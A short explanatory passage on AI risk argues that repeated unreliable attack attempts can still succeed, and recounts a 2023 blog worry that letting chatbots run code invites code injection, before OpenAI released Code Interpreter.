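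Unreliability also matters less when failure is cheap. A bookkeeper needs every total to be right. Someone trying to break into a computer may need only one success. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Real attempts are rarely independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders. But a system that fails 90% of the time can still do harm, even though it would be useless for accounting.

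Giving a model tools can also create risks. In February 2023, after ChatGPT had failed to multiply two nine-digit numbers, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that a later version might recognise a mathematical question, write a program and run it. He thought this was "probably too dangerous" because of code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run harmful code. That July, OpenAI released Code Interpreter, which let ChatGPT write and run programs.
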